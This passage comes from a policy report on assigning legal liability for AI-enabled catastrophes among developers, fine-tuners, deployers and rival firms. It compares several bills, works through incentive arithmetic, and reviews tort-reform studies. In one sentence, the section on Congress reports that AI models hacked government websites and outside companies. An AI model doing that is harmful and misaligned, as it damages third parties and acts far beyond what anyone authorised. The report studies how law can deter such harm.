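A trial under this bill would look much like a negligence trial, even though product liability is nominally strict. To decide whether a model is defective, the court would consider how thoroughly the developer tested it, whether its safeguards could withstand foreseeable tricks and removal by fine-tuning, and whether anyone monitored its use after release. Two provisions favor the victims. A developer could not win just by showing that it matched the state of the art, and if it failed to keep the required records for six years, the court could assume they would have hurt its case.

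The bill is harsher on deployers than negligence law. A deployer could take every reasonable precaution and still owe damages for a defect the developer left in the model, if the deployer's decision to offer the model was a proximate cause of the harm. Deployers would therefore have a strong reason to choose their suppliers carefully. When dividing the damages, the court would consider who contributed to the defect and who had access to information about the model's risks, so the developer should normally bear the largest share if it can pay.

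The bill makes each company liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause, and that phrase could undo much of this. Defense lawyers would surely argue that it limits a company's liability to its own share, which would make the liability several rather than joint. The better reading is that the liability is joint, because the bill also gives companies a right of contribution, and a company that had paid only its own share would have nothing to recover.

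The bill treats fine-tuners quite differently than the ARCH Act does, partly because of how it defines a frontier developer. A company qualifies if it either has carried out a 10²⁶ training run or develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, so a fine-tuner with modest computing power can qualify. If the fine-tuner materially enhanced the model's abilities, it would count as a manufacturer alongside the base developer.

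The base developer can avoid liability only by proving that someone else substantially altered the model. The developer must show that the change affected the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change proximately caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count, and neither does a modification that the developer should have known its release would enable. Since developers know that people remove safeguards from open-weight models, this defense would rarely help the company that published the weights.

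| Fine-tuner | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who cheaply removes an open-weight model's safeguards and republishes it | Not liable, but the original developer is if it meets the compute threshold | Liable, probably together with the original developer |
| A company that adapts a frontier model for its own product with modest computing | Normally exempt | Liable if the model is defective and the company's conduct was a proximate cause |
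| A company whose own further training exceeds 10²⁶ operations | Liable, together with the base developer if that also qualifies | Liable as a manufacturer if the model is defective |

### Friedman's plan to make rivals pay

Both model bills impose liability only on parties connected to the harmful AI model. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes also charging other frontier companies for whatever the responsible company cannot pay.

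Friedman takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations. When an insurer fails, these associations collect money from the other insurers in the state to pay its customers' claims. He argues that AI needs something similar because no single company could cover the worst disasters. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

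Under the plan, the shared payment would begin only after a court held the responsible company liable under negligence or whatever other rule applied. Friedman concedes that if courts rarely find AI companies liable, their rivals will have little to fear. His plan would therefore be a stronger deterrent in a state that had adopted strict liability than in one where victims had to prove negligence.

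Friedman considers several possible triggers:

- **Exhaustion.** The rivals pay only after the responsible company has used up everything it has. He finds this the cleanest answer to moral hazard.
- **A fixed sum.** The rivals pay any part of a judgment above a set amount.
- **A percentage.** The rivals pay once the damages exceed a given part of what the responsible company could afford.
- **An official's decision.** A designated agency decides when the rivals must pay.

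He hesitates over exhaustion because bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or transfer its staff and technology to a less scrupulous company. He suggests that exhaustion could be the normal rule, with exceptions. But every frontier company could claim to be close to such a discovery, and an agency would have to judge the claim during a disaster.

Friedman would divide the shortfall among the rivals according to their riskiness, using a formula based on factors such as computing power, the number of parameters (a measure of a model's size) and revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, also charges banks by formula. If the responsible company fell $4 billion short and its three rivals had risk scores of 5, 3 and 2, they would pay $2 billion, $1.2 billion and $0.8 billion.

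With the inputs Friedman names, the formula would mostly reward companies for being small, although he expects it to reward caution because a safer company would owe less. If the largest rival doubled its spending on safety tests, its computing power, parameters and revenue would not change, so it would still owe $2 billion. If it shrank until its score fell to 2.5, it would owe about $1.3 billion. To reward caution, the formula would need inputs such as test results or security audits, which are harder to measure and easier to dispute.

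Friedman hopes his plan would lead rival companies to cooperate on safety. Today, a company that invents a better way to detect dangerous behavior in a model has little reason to give it away, and can hardly sell it if others can copy it. If the company had to help pay for its rivals' disasters, sharing the method with them would protect its own money. Friedman also expects companies to negotiate common safety practices and outside audits, but these agreements would be voluntary, and his plan gives no company the power to inspect a rival that refuses.

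### Bills in Congress

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, after AI companies had disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and outside companies. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to cover the companies that build AI agents and the people or companies that operate them.

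*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US bill that would set separate liability tests for operators and developers of AI agents. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims.

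The test for developers seems broader than the one Hawley first described. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he planned to make companies liable for *reckless* design, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Failing to take reasonable safeguards is closer to ordinary negligence. At Hawley's hearing the day before the announcement, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers. He warned that hacking laws can fail against AI because they often require proof of intent.

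Neither 葉 nor Roll Call reports any provision for joint liability. Under the two tests, a developer and an operator could both be liable for the same attack, each for its own conduct, but the tests do not determine whether victims could collect full damages from either. The bill concerns hacking, so it could cover an AI-assisted attack on a power grid but not a biological weapon.

A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would clarify when developers are liable for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue them. That would help victims of an attack, but the draft as Wu describes it does not address how to divide damages among several firms.

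The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, comes closer to collective liability because it ties a deployer's liability to the developer's finances. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that developers could face strict liability and other product claims, while deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorized modifications. A deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. A company that built its product on a model from a small or foreign developer would be less likely to be dismissed. This would probably encourage deployers to choose suppliers that can pay damages, whether or not those suppliers are careful.

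### Protection instead of liability

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which the government would license private bodies to certify developers that met a higher standard of care. In exchange, certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models, which are the claims that victims of an attack would bring.

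Ball wants several certifiers to compete because he doubts that a government regulator could adapt fast enough. Because individual models change almost weekly, the certifiers would examine the whole company, including its internal practices and the models it uses internally. Competing certifiers would be tempted to attract customers by being lenient, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

Ball's plan has a clear advantage over damages because a certifier can require better safeguards before anyone is hurt. But a developer that expected to win its lawsuits anyway would have little reason to accept inspections in return for protection from them, so the plan would attract more companies if the alternative were strict liability.

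Certification could shift liability to the rest of the supply chain. If the developer in the $10 billion example were protected, the fine-tuner and the deployer might be the only companies left to sue. Under joint and several liability, they could have to pay the developer's half as well, unless the law reduced the victims' claim by the protected share. That risk would give them a reason to watch the developer, but the developer would have no financial reason to watch them beyond its certifier's requirements.

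Other proposals would protect developers without requiring certification. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework that would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. The Trump administration took the opposite position in September 2026. In a CNBC interview, Treasury Secretary Bessent accused the AI laboratories of warning about a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield". He refused the request and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

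There is little evidence of such a request. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports Bessent's accusation but names no laboratory that had asked for a shield. Pringle instead describes a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for government support to coordinate safety standards and make them legally binding. A company could want both binding standards and legal protection, and Ball's plan offers roughly that combination. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill also shows that at least one laboratory favors limits on liability for catastrophes.

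Bessent's refusal does not mean he supports collective liability. A week later, AI executives signed a commitment at the White House that, according to Roll Call, makes "every company" responsible for developing "its own technology safely". President Trump called the document "morally binding". Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is legally unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm at all, or whether users share the responsibility.

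### Where compute providers stand

None of these proposals, as published or reported, makes a company liable merely for renting out chips. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act comes closest, because it counts hosting a model as distribution and lacks the ARCH Act's express exemption for compute providers. Under the bill, Microsoft would probably be a distributor or deployer when it offers Kimi K3.1 Pro through its Foundry platform. SpaceX would probably be neither when it rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, because Anthropic runs the models and finds the customers. The bill also would not clearly cover a cloud company whose customer rented a few chips and privately ran an open-weight model on them, which an attacker might well do to avoid a developer's monitoring.

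| Proposal | Who is liable | Trigger | Standard | How firms share the damages | Compute providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers in the chain of development | A catastrophe caused by a frontier model | Strict liability | Joint and several, with contribution | Exempt unless they shape the model or share control with its developer |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | Any harm caused by a defective model | Product defect | Joint and several, with contribution | Covered if they host or offer the model |
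| Friedman's shared residual liability | Rival frontier companies, after the responsible one | Damages beyond what the responsible company can pay, or another threshold | Whatever existing law requires | Rivals split the excess by risk score | Not covered merely for renting chips |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking by an agent | Knowledge for operators, lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | No joint liability reported | Not named |
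| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | Easier suits by third parties | No joint liability reported | Not named |
| Ball's certification | Developers that do not join | Misuse by customers | Existing law, with protection for certified developers | Existing law | Not covered |

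## How shared damages change what each firm spends on safety

Whether any of these proposals would prevent attacks depends on how companies respond to the threat of damages. Economists have studied that question since the early 1980s, mostly for farms, landfills and power plants, and their results can be applied to AI with a little arithmetic.

Suppose there is a 0.3 percent chance each year that an attacker uses an AI product to do $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $300 million a year. A developer and a deployer supply the product, and each can take one precaution that costs $60 million a year and lowers the annual chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points. The developer might train the model more thoroughly to refuse dangerous requests, and the deployer might check who its customers are. Each precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm for $60 million, so society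 should want both. Assume that each firm minimizes its own expected costs.

### Equal shares between solvent firms

Under strict liability in equal shares, each firm owes $50 billion after an attack. A precaution saves the firm that takes it $50 million a year in expected damages but costs it $60 million, so neither firm takes one. The table shows yearly costs in millions of dollars, including precautions and expected damages.

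| What the firms do | Developer | Deployer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Only the developer acts | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| Both act | 110 | 110 | 220 |

Each firm would save $40 million if both acted, but each does better still by leaving the spending to the other. Both would therefore gain from a contract in which they promise to act, provided each can check that the other complies, and supporters of collective liability are counting on that gain.

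Dividing the damages differently would not give every firm enough reason to take precautions. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in 1982, for teams in which people can see what the whole team produces but not how hard each member works. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) goes through the proof. When output falls, nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay must be cut by enough to deter each person from slacking. In a team of *n* people, the cuts must add up to about *n* times the lost output. But a team that divides exactly what it produces can cut its total pay only by the amount it lost. In the AI example, each firm would have to bear more than $60 billion of the damages before its precaution paid for itself, and two such shares would exceed the $100 billion total. The problem gets worse with more firms. If five firms split the damages equally, each would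 save only $20 million by acting.

Holmström dropped the requirement that the members' payments add up to the team's output. In Border's version, members receive a fixed bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing if it falls short, and no member gets what is left over. The equivalent for liability is to charge each firm the full $100 billion. Each precaution then saves the firm that takes it $100 million, so both firms take precautions. The victims need only $100 billion, so the other $100 billion would have to go to someone else, such as the treasury.

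The theorem assumes that each member's effort adds smoothly to the total, but AI safeguards may not work that way. Suppose an attacker can get around either firm's precaution alone, but the two together lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. Even if the firms split damages equally, taking the precaution saves a firm $100 million if the other firm also acts, but nothing otherwise. Each firm then needs confidence that the other will act, which monitoring could provide.

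### When courts can see who was careless

Holmström's problem arises because nobody can tell who put in too little effort. A court often can, at least roughly, and under negligence it makes only careless firms pay damages. If the developer takes its precaution and the deployer does not, the deployer alone owes $100 billion if a catastrophe occurs. At a 0.2 percent annual chance, its expected cost is $200 million a year. If both are careless, each expects to pay $150 million a year. A careful firm pays only the $60 million for its precaution, so both firms take precautions whatever they expect of each other.

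*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) reaches the same result for two firms that dump waste at one landfill. If both firms can pay and the court sets the standard of care correctly, the only stable outcome under joint and several liability for negligence is that both are careful. Several liability can fail to produce this outcome because a careless firm owes only its own share of the damages, and the victims cannot collect the rest from a firm that was careful.

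In their main version, a careless firm pays only for harm that proper care would have prevented. In the AI example, this cuts what the deployer's carelessness would cost from $200 million to $100 million a year. Under joint and several liability, the deployer would still take the precaution. If it owed only a half share, it would skip the precaution, saving $60 million and owing $50 million in damages.

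A jury that divides damages by fault would not normally assign a share to a careful developer, but it might assign one to the attacker. If a Texas jury assigned 70 percent to an attacker who had vanished, the careless deployer would owe $30 billion for an attack that its precaution would have stopped, or an expected $30 million a year. The attacker's share can therefore remove the deployer's reason to be careful.

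Strict liability can also work between solvent firms if contribution depends on who was careful. Suppose a careless firm must reimburse a careful one for everything, while two firms that behaved alike split the damages. If the developer was careful, the deployer would pay $110 million a year if it took precautions and $200 million if it did not. If the developer was careless, the deployer would pay $60 million or $150 million. Both firms would therefore take precautions. The ARCH Act's formula for contribution is not based on care, so a careful developer would not necessarily owe less. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act, under which contribution depends on who contributed to the defect, is better in this respect. Courts do not reliably choose good formulas on their own. Kornhauser and Revesz concluded in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989) that several common-law rules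 for dividing damages are inefficient.

These figures assume that victims win every case they should win. Kornhauser and Revesz give the example of a plaintiff with a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants and an independent 50 percent chance of beating each. Under several liability, the plaintiff expects to recover $50. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the full $100 by beating either defendant, so the expected recovery is $75. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, regards this difference as important because it affects how much care defendants take, and says lawyers had largely missed it. In the AI example, though, each firm would still expect to pay only $37.5 billion after an attack under joint and several liability, and a $60 million precaution would save it only $37.5 million.

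### A rich developer and a poor deployer

Now suppose the developer has $80 billion in assets and the deployer has $1 billion. Both are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the full damages they might owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that such a party treats any debt larger than its assets as if it equaled them. This is also one reason damages seldom deter attackers. The deployer has at most $1 billion to lose, so its precaution saves it $1 million a year, and raising its legal share of the damages does not change that saving.

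The developer's share matters a great deal. Under joint and several strict liability, the victims would take all $80 billion from the developer and $1 billion from the deployer, leaving $19 billion unpaid. The developer's yearly costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| Precautions taken | Developer's spending | Its expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Its own | 60 | 160 | 220 |
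| Its own and the deployer's, with the developer paying for both | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The developer takes its own precaution. It would also pay for the deployer's, perhaps through a lower price for access to the model, if it could verify that the deployer had taken it. Paying for the deployer's precaution leaves the developer $20 million better off, so it would spend up to that much on checking. Society should be willing to spend up to $40 million. The developer's incentive is still too weak because it ignores the $19 billion it cannot pay.

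If the law instead limited the developer's liability to half the damages, either precaution would save it only $50 million, so it would pay for neither.

The deployer has little reason to monitor the developer in return. The developer's precaution saves the deployer $1 million a year, which might pay for a few employees to read safety reports but not for an inspection of how the developer trains its models. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* predicts that joint and several liability will make AI companies "across all sizes" invest more in alignment and insurance. But the liability rule alone would give a company as poor as the deployer almost no reason to invest more, and any improvement would have to come through a richer partner.

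Shavell listed extending liability to other parties as one remedy for the judgment-proof problem, provided that the added party has its own assets at stake and can control what the injurer does.

Under a negligence rule, by contrast, the developer would take its own precaution and owe nothing, whatever the deployer did. The deployer would skip its precaution, because carelessness would cost it only about $2 million a year in expected damages. The chance of an attack would stay at 0.2 percent, and the developer would have no financial reason to lower it further.

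That changes if due care includes monitoring. Suppose a court would find the developer negligent unless it made sure the deployer took its precaution. Ignoring this duty would expose the developer to $160 million a year in expected damages, while complying would cost $60 million plus the cost of checking. The developer would therefore pay up to $100 million for checking, far more than under strict liability. But current law mostly expects such checks only from a supplier that had reason to suspect a problem.

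Shavell's model supports Ramakrishnan's point that negligence can give judgment-proof firms a stronger reason than strict liability does to take precautions themselves. In the example, a developer needs more than $60 billion in assets before its own precaution is worthwhile under strict liability, while $20 billion is enough under negligence if the deployer is careless.

This advantage depends on which attacks a careless firm must pay for. If courts charge it only for attacks that its precaution would have prevented, the threshold under negligence also rises to $60 billion. The same change would reverse the result in Ramakrishnan's example of a developer with $5 billion, where the advanced safety program was $10 million cheaper than the basic one. The advanced program would have prevented only half of the catastrophes that happen under the basic one. If the firm were charged only for that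 half, it would pay $35 million with the basic program and $50 million with the advanced one, so it would choose the basic one. His case for negligence therefore depends on courts being generous to victims on causation, as he expects them to be.

### When joint liability makes a firm give up

Joint and several liability can deter less than several liability when some firms are poor. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect, in which one firm's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. In their example, one firm, Row, has no assets, so under joint and several liability the other firm, Column, must pay for everything. If Column is rich enough, it dumps less waste than it would under several liability. But if the whole bill would bankrupt Column, it has no more reason than Row to limit its dumping, whereas under several liability it would have dumped less if it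 could afford its own share.

The two precautions in the AI example make an attack less likely without reducing the damage it would do, so they do not show this effect. The developer could also install an emergency shutdown system, which would cost it $10 million a year and cut the damage from $100 billion to $90 billion. Under joint and several liability, the developer would lose its entire $80 billion with or without the system, so the system is worth nothing to it. With a half share, the system would cut what the developer owes from $50 billion to $45 billion. At a 0.3 percent chance of attack, this saves the developer an average of $15 million a year, which is more than the system costs, so it installs the system.

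Joint and several liability can therefore strengthen a developer's reasons to prevent an attack while weakening its reasons to contain one. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that which rule is better depends on how much each defendant can pay. This result is hard to apply to AI companies, because their wealth can change faster than legislatures revise liability rules.

### When nobody can check

The developer would pay for the deployer's precaution only if it could verify that the deployer had taken it. Otherwise the deployer could accept the $60 million and do nothing, since the precaution is worth only $1 million to the deployer, and the developer would foresee this.

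A firm might try paying a deployer for results, with a bonus for every year without an attack. But the deployer's precaution raises its chance of keeping the bonus by only about one in a thousand, so the bonus would have to be about $59 billion a year to make the deployer spend $60 million. Ordinary accidents are frequent enough that a firm can judge a partner by its record, but careless and careful deployers alike will usually go decades without a catastrophe.

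The developer could still refuse to serve the deployer. If serving it adds 0.1 points to the risk, the developer expects to lose $80 million a year in damages and should drop it unless it earns more than that from the deployer. The developer could also charge all such customers more. Since it cannot tell careful customers from careless ones, the careful ones would pay for the others' risk, and some would presumably leave.

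Compulsory insurance has the same problem. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), studies of environmental liability find strong evidence that judgment-proof companies are less careful, and insurance mandates can improve outcomes. A mandate is necessary because such a company has no reason to insure against debts it would never pay. If the deployer had to buy cover for the full $100 billion, and the developer had already acted, a fair premium would be $200 million a year without the deployer's precaution and $100 million with it. If the insurer could verify the precaution, the $100 million annual saving would give the deployer a good reason to take it. If the insurer could not, Shavell's model predicts that a fully insured firm would take no care at all, because even its own assets would no longer be at risk.

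The deployer might not be able to afford either premium. Shavell saw some value in that, because a company that cannot cover the expected harm of an activity perhaps should not do it. He preferred premiums to a rule requiring firms to hold large assets, which would also exclude firms able to pay for the expected harm but not for an actual disaster. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that either requirement may wrongly keep out some firms with few assets.

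Kathleen Segerson proposed a method that does not require observing individual firms. *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson 1985, published as a journal article in 1988) considers farms whose fertilizer and pesticides wash into a stream. An authority can measure pollution in the stream, but watching every farm would cost too much, and the weather also affects pollution levels. Segerson would make each farm's payment depend on the whole group's pollution. A farm might pay a tax for each unit above a target and receive a credit for each unit below it, or pay a fixed penalty whenever pollution in the stream exceeded the target.

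A farm in this scheme gains nothing from having many neighbors, because their payments do not reduce its own. Segerson set each farm's rate so that the farm would choose the socially best level of effort, and she did not require the payments to add up to the damage. In the AI example, a fixed penalty of slightly more than $60 billion per firm would make both firms act, if both could pay it.

Segerson acknowledged that an authority would need to know a great deal to set the rates, including the cost of each farm's precautions and their effect on the stream. Nobody has such estimates for catastrophic misuse, or can get them by taking regular readings, as with a stream. Firms that cooperate could also overspend on safety. If two solvent firms each owed the full $100 billion, a precaution that prevents $100 million of harm would save them $200 million together. If they made decisions jointly,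 they would be willing to spend $150 million on it, which is wasteful. A deployer with only $1 billion would still save just $1 million by acting, however large the penalty.

### When the damage exceeds everyone's wealth

Pooling makes more assets available to pay damages, but Gabriel Weil has objected that joint liability raises the largest harm companies could pay for by less than a factor of ten. It also does nothing if a catastrophe leaves no one alive to sue, or no working courts.

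Suppose the attack would do $10 trillion of damage instead of $100 billion. Each precaution would then prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year but still save the developer only $80 million. If four rivals with $80 billion each were liable for whatever damages the developer could not pay, the attack would bankrupt all five companies. A precaution would save each of them $80 million a year, or $400 million in total, which is five times the developer's incentive alone but only 4 percent of the benefit to society. The rivals would help with cheap measures, but many expensive ones that society badly needs would still cost the companies more than they saved.

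Pooling looks better for the original $100 billion attack. Under Friedman's plan, if the pool covered the $19 billion that the developer and deployer could not pay, two equally risky rivals would owe $9.5 billion each. Each would save an expected $9.5 million a year from a precaution that lowers the chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points. Neither would pay $60 million for it, but either might share a safety technique that costs little to pass on.

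The trigger for the rivals' liability matters more than their own modest incentives. If the rivals pay only after the developer has lost everything, the developer still saves $80 million by taking its own precaution. If they pay all damages above $40 billion, the developer saves only $40 million and stops taking the precaution. Each rival would then owe roughly $30 billion, but neither would find it worthwhile to pay for the missing precaution alone. This supports Friedman's preference for making rivals pay only once the developer's assets are exhausted.

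### Customers who cannot leave

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a deployer that monitors the vendor of its AI system, the reverse of the earlier case in which the developer monitored the deployer. The vendor first decides how open to inspection the system will be and how much to spend on reducing harm. The deployer then decides whether to adopt the system and how closely to monitor it. Monitoring is useful because it can produce evidence, which can help the deployer recover some of its losses and which a regulator needs in order to penalize the vendor.

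The model turns on how hard it is to change vendors. A deployer that has built its software around one system has a weaker threat to leave, so evidence of a problem is worth less to it. It monitors less, the vendor faces fewer penalties, and the vendor spends less on reducing harm. Burnat and Davidson divide the deployer's ability to recover its losses by one plus the switching cost. In their worked example, the probability of harm is 60 percent before the vendor does anything:

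| Setting | Switching cost | Monitoring by the deployer | Reduction in risk by the vendor | Remaining probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in deployer, no independent audit | 9 | 0.03 | 23 points | 37% |
| Easier switching, no independent audit | 1 | 0.10 | 33 points | 27% |
| Easier switching and a strong independent audit | 1 | 0 | 60 points | 0% |

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. In the last setting, the deployer stops monitoring because the vendor has removed all the risk, so a lack of monitoring is not always a bad sign.

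The vendor in this model never makes its system more open to inspection than customers or regulators require, because extra openness would only help others penalize it. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the paperwork is in order but the vendor does too little about the actual harm. Liability tied directly to harm gives the vendor an incentive that hiding evidence does not weaken, although they present this as a benchmark, not a description of current law. Exposing the deployer to more of the harm also helps, because it then monitors more closely. The model explains why a dependent customer is a poor monitor, but it has one vendor, a single round of decisions and no malicious attackers, so it cannot predict how much damage an attacker would do.

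*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one AI provider and several competing customers. It covers more ordinary failures, such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, and leaves out catastrophes. The provider may spend too little on safety because its fees do not capture everything its customers gain from a safer model. Tsoy reports similar results when the provider is liable for accidents. That makes sense if prices can adjust to whichever firm is liable. It would not hold for the $80 billion developer and the $1 billion deployer, because most of the damages would go unpaid if liability moved to the deployer.

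### The conditions for monitoring

A firm will pay for another firm's precaution, and check that it was taken, if

*drop in the chance of an attack × what the paying firm would lose in an attack > cost of the precaution + cost of checking.*

For the developer under joint and several strict liability, the left side is $80 million and the right side is $60 million plus the cost of checking. The left side is that large only if several conditions hold.

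The loss has to fall heavily on one firm, or on a few that can agree to share the cost of precautions. Suppose the law also makes a cloud company with $80 billion liable, and the two rich firms split what the deployer cannot pay. Each would owe $49.5 billion. Victims would now receive full compensation, but a $60 million precaution would save each rich firm only $49.5 million, so the developer would stop taking even its own. The two firms could each pay $30 million toward the precaution, but that would require an agreement that was unnecessary when the developer faced the loss alone. Adding another wealthy defendant can therefore improve compensation while reducing care.

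The monitor must also remain liable even when it has been careful itself, or the law must treat monitoring as part of being careful. This is the main argument for strict liability in the supply chain. A negligence rule often gives a poor firm more reason to be careful, but it gives a rich firm that is already careful little reason to monitor others.

Checking has to be easy, and the monitor has to be able to act on what it learns. In models of joint borrowing, neighbors can observe one another more easily than a bank can, but an AI developer may have no such advantage in observing its customers. The developer may well be able to refuse service, but refusal helps the public only if the customer then becomes safer or goes without a model. If the customer switches to an open-weight model, the developer escapes liability while the chance of an attack stays about the same.

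Finally, monitoring must be cheaper for the firm than avoiding the liability. If the developer could put the risky business into a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets, and courts respected the separation, each precaution would save the developer $1 million a year instead of $80 million.

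## What joint liability has done in tort and environmental law

In theory, joint and several liability can make firms either more or less careful. Most American states cut the rule back, largely between 1985 and 1992, which provides something close to a test. A typical reform lets victims collect the full damages only from a defendant that bears at least half the blame. The best-known studies found fewer accidents after these reforms, although there should have been more if joint liability had been making rich defendants supervise their partners.

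### Childbirth and accidental deaths

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, compared American births from 1989 to 2001 before and after states changed their laws. Where a state cut back joint liability, Caesarean sections fell by about 7 percent, and complications that a doctor can sometimes prevent, such as excessive bleeding, fell by 13 percent. Healthier mothers probably don't explain these declines, because complications that doctors can hardly ever cause, such as a breech baby, did not change. Newborns' health scores did not change either.

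The reforms mainly moved liability from one defendant to another, which helps explain how reducing a defendant's liability could lead to more care. Suppose a mother wins $1 million, and the jury assigns 60 percent of the blame to the doctor and 40 percent to the hospital. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from the hospital, which then has to seek $600,000 from the doctor. After the reform, the hospital owes her only $400,000, and she has to seek the rest from the doctor.

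Doctors seldom pay such sums themselves, because they are insured and their premiums don't depend on their own record. But any settlement paid on a doctor's behalf goes into a federal database that hospitals can search, so doctors have good reason to avoid being sued. In theory, the hospital's right of contribution should have worried doctors just as much before the reforms. If Currie and MacLeod are right, it didn't, which is a reason not to rely on contribution to give each firm in the AI supply chain the correct incentive.

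Reforms that courts struck down as unconstitutional allowed a further check, because the old rule then applied even to births that took place while the reform was in force. Doctors who expected such a ruling therefore had a reason to change their behavior early, and preventable complications did rise in the year before reforms were struck down.

The Caesarean result has not held up well. *Do tort reforms impact the incidence of birth by cesarean section?* (2017) traces it to an unstated assumption about births with no recorded method of delivery. Among the 98.4 percent of births with a confirmed method, the reforms had no significant effect. Fewer Caesareans would also not clearly mean better care. *The Differential Effects of Malpractice Reform* (Cano-Urbina and Montanera, 2018) reports that 31 percent of malpractice claims in one set concerned a Caesarean performed late or not at all, and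 only 3 percent an unnecessary one.

The evidence on complications is stronger but still mixed. *Does Higher Malpractice Pressure Deter Medical Errors?* (Iizuka, 2013) used hospital data from 1994 to 2007 and also found fewer preventable complications after states cut back joint liability. *Tort Laws and Elective Early-term Induction of Labor* examined 665,491 births and found that doctors were less likely to induce labor early, a risky practice, in states where each defendant pays only its own share. By contrast, *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?* (Yang, Studdert and colleagues, 2012) studied millions of births and found no link between any of the reforms and four kinds of bad outcome.

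Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, looked beyond medicine and tracked accidental deaths in every state from 1981 to 2004. They left out car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. Many of the remaining deaths were from falls, drownings, suffocation and fires. Cutting back joint liability reduced these deaths by 2.8 percent, which would have meant about 1,400 fewer deaths a year if every state had done it.

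Three findings make a real effect more plausible. The reduction in deaths grew with time, from about 2 percent for reforms less than two years old to 4.6 percent for those older than five. Deaths outside hospitals fell too, so better emergency treatment can't explain the whole change. And deaths did not appear to be falling faster in the reforming states than elsewhere in the two years before the reforms took effect.

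The result depends on the method. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, had found no significant effect. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to treating overdoses separately, and also to allowing for each state's own trend in deaths. Both choices are sensible, but a 3 percent effect that appears under only one of two reasonable methods is too uncertain to base a law on.

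Carvell and colleagues suggest that the reforms worked by bringing more people into court. A rich defendant that owes only its own share can pay less by showing that others were to blame, so it has a reason to identify them and gather evidence against them. Even someone with no money may take more care to avoid having to testify. The researchers measured deaths, though, and did not observe what any defendant did.

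Less liability is not always safer. In the same data, accidental deaths rose by about 4.5 percent when states let defendants subtract a victim's insurance payments from the damages. That reform reduced the total defendants paid, whereas cutting back joint liability mostly changed who paid. Together, the two results suggest that damages deter carelessness, and do so better when the careless person pays them.

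Avraham (2007), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice*, found that limits on joint liability reduced the number of malpractice settlements paid each year between 1991 and 1998. Fewer injuries could explain some of that drop, but some victims presumably collected less money than they otherwise would have.

The most useful finding for AI is that easing joint liability did not increase accidents, which it should have done if large organizations, the usual targets, had been good at supervising everyone else. However, most of these accidents did not involve a firm with much power over its co-defendants. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* notes that economists generally favor joint liability where one party can monitor and control the rest, as a main contractor can with its subcontractors, and separate shares where the parties act independently.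 Carvell and colleagues found no effect on people of working age, possibly because workers' compensation and safety regulation already govern accidents on the job. Their study therefore provides little evidence about workplaces where a contractor could have supervised others. A developer that serves a model from its own computers has some of a contractor's power over its customers, but the publisher of an open-weight model has almost none.

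### Superfund and toxic waste

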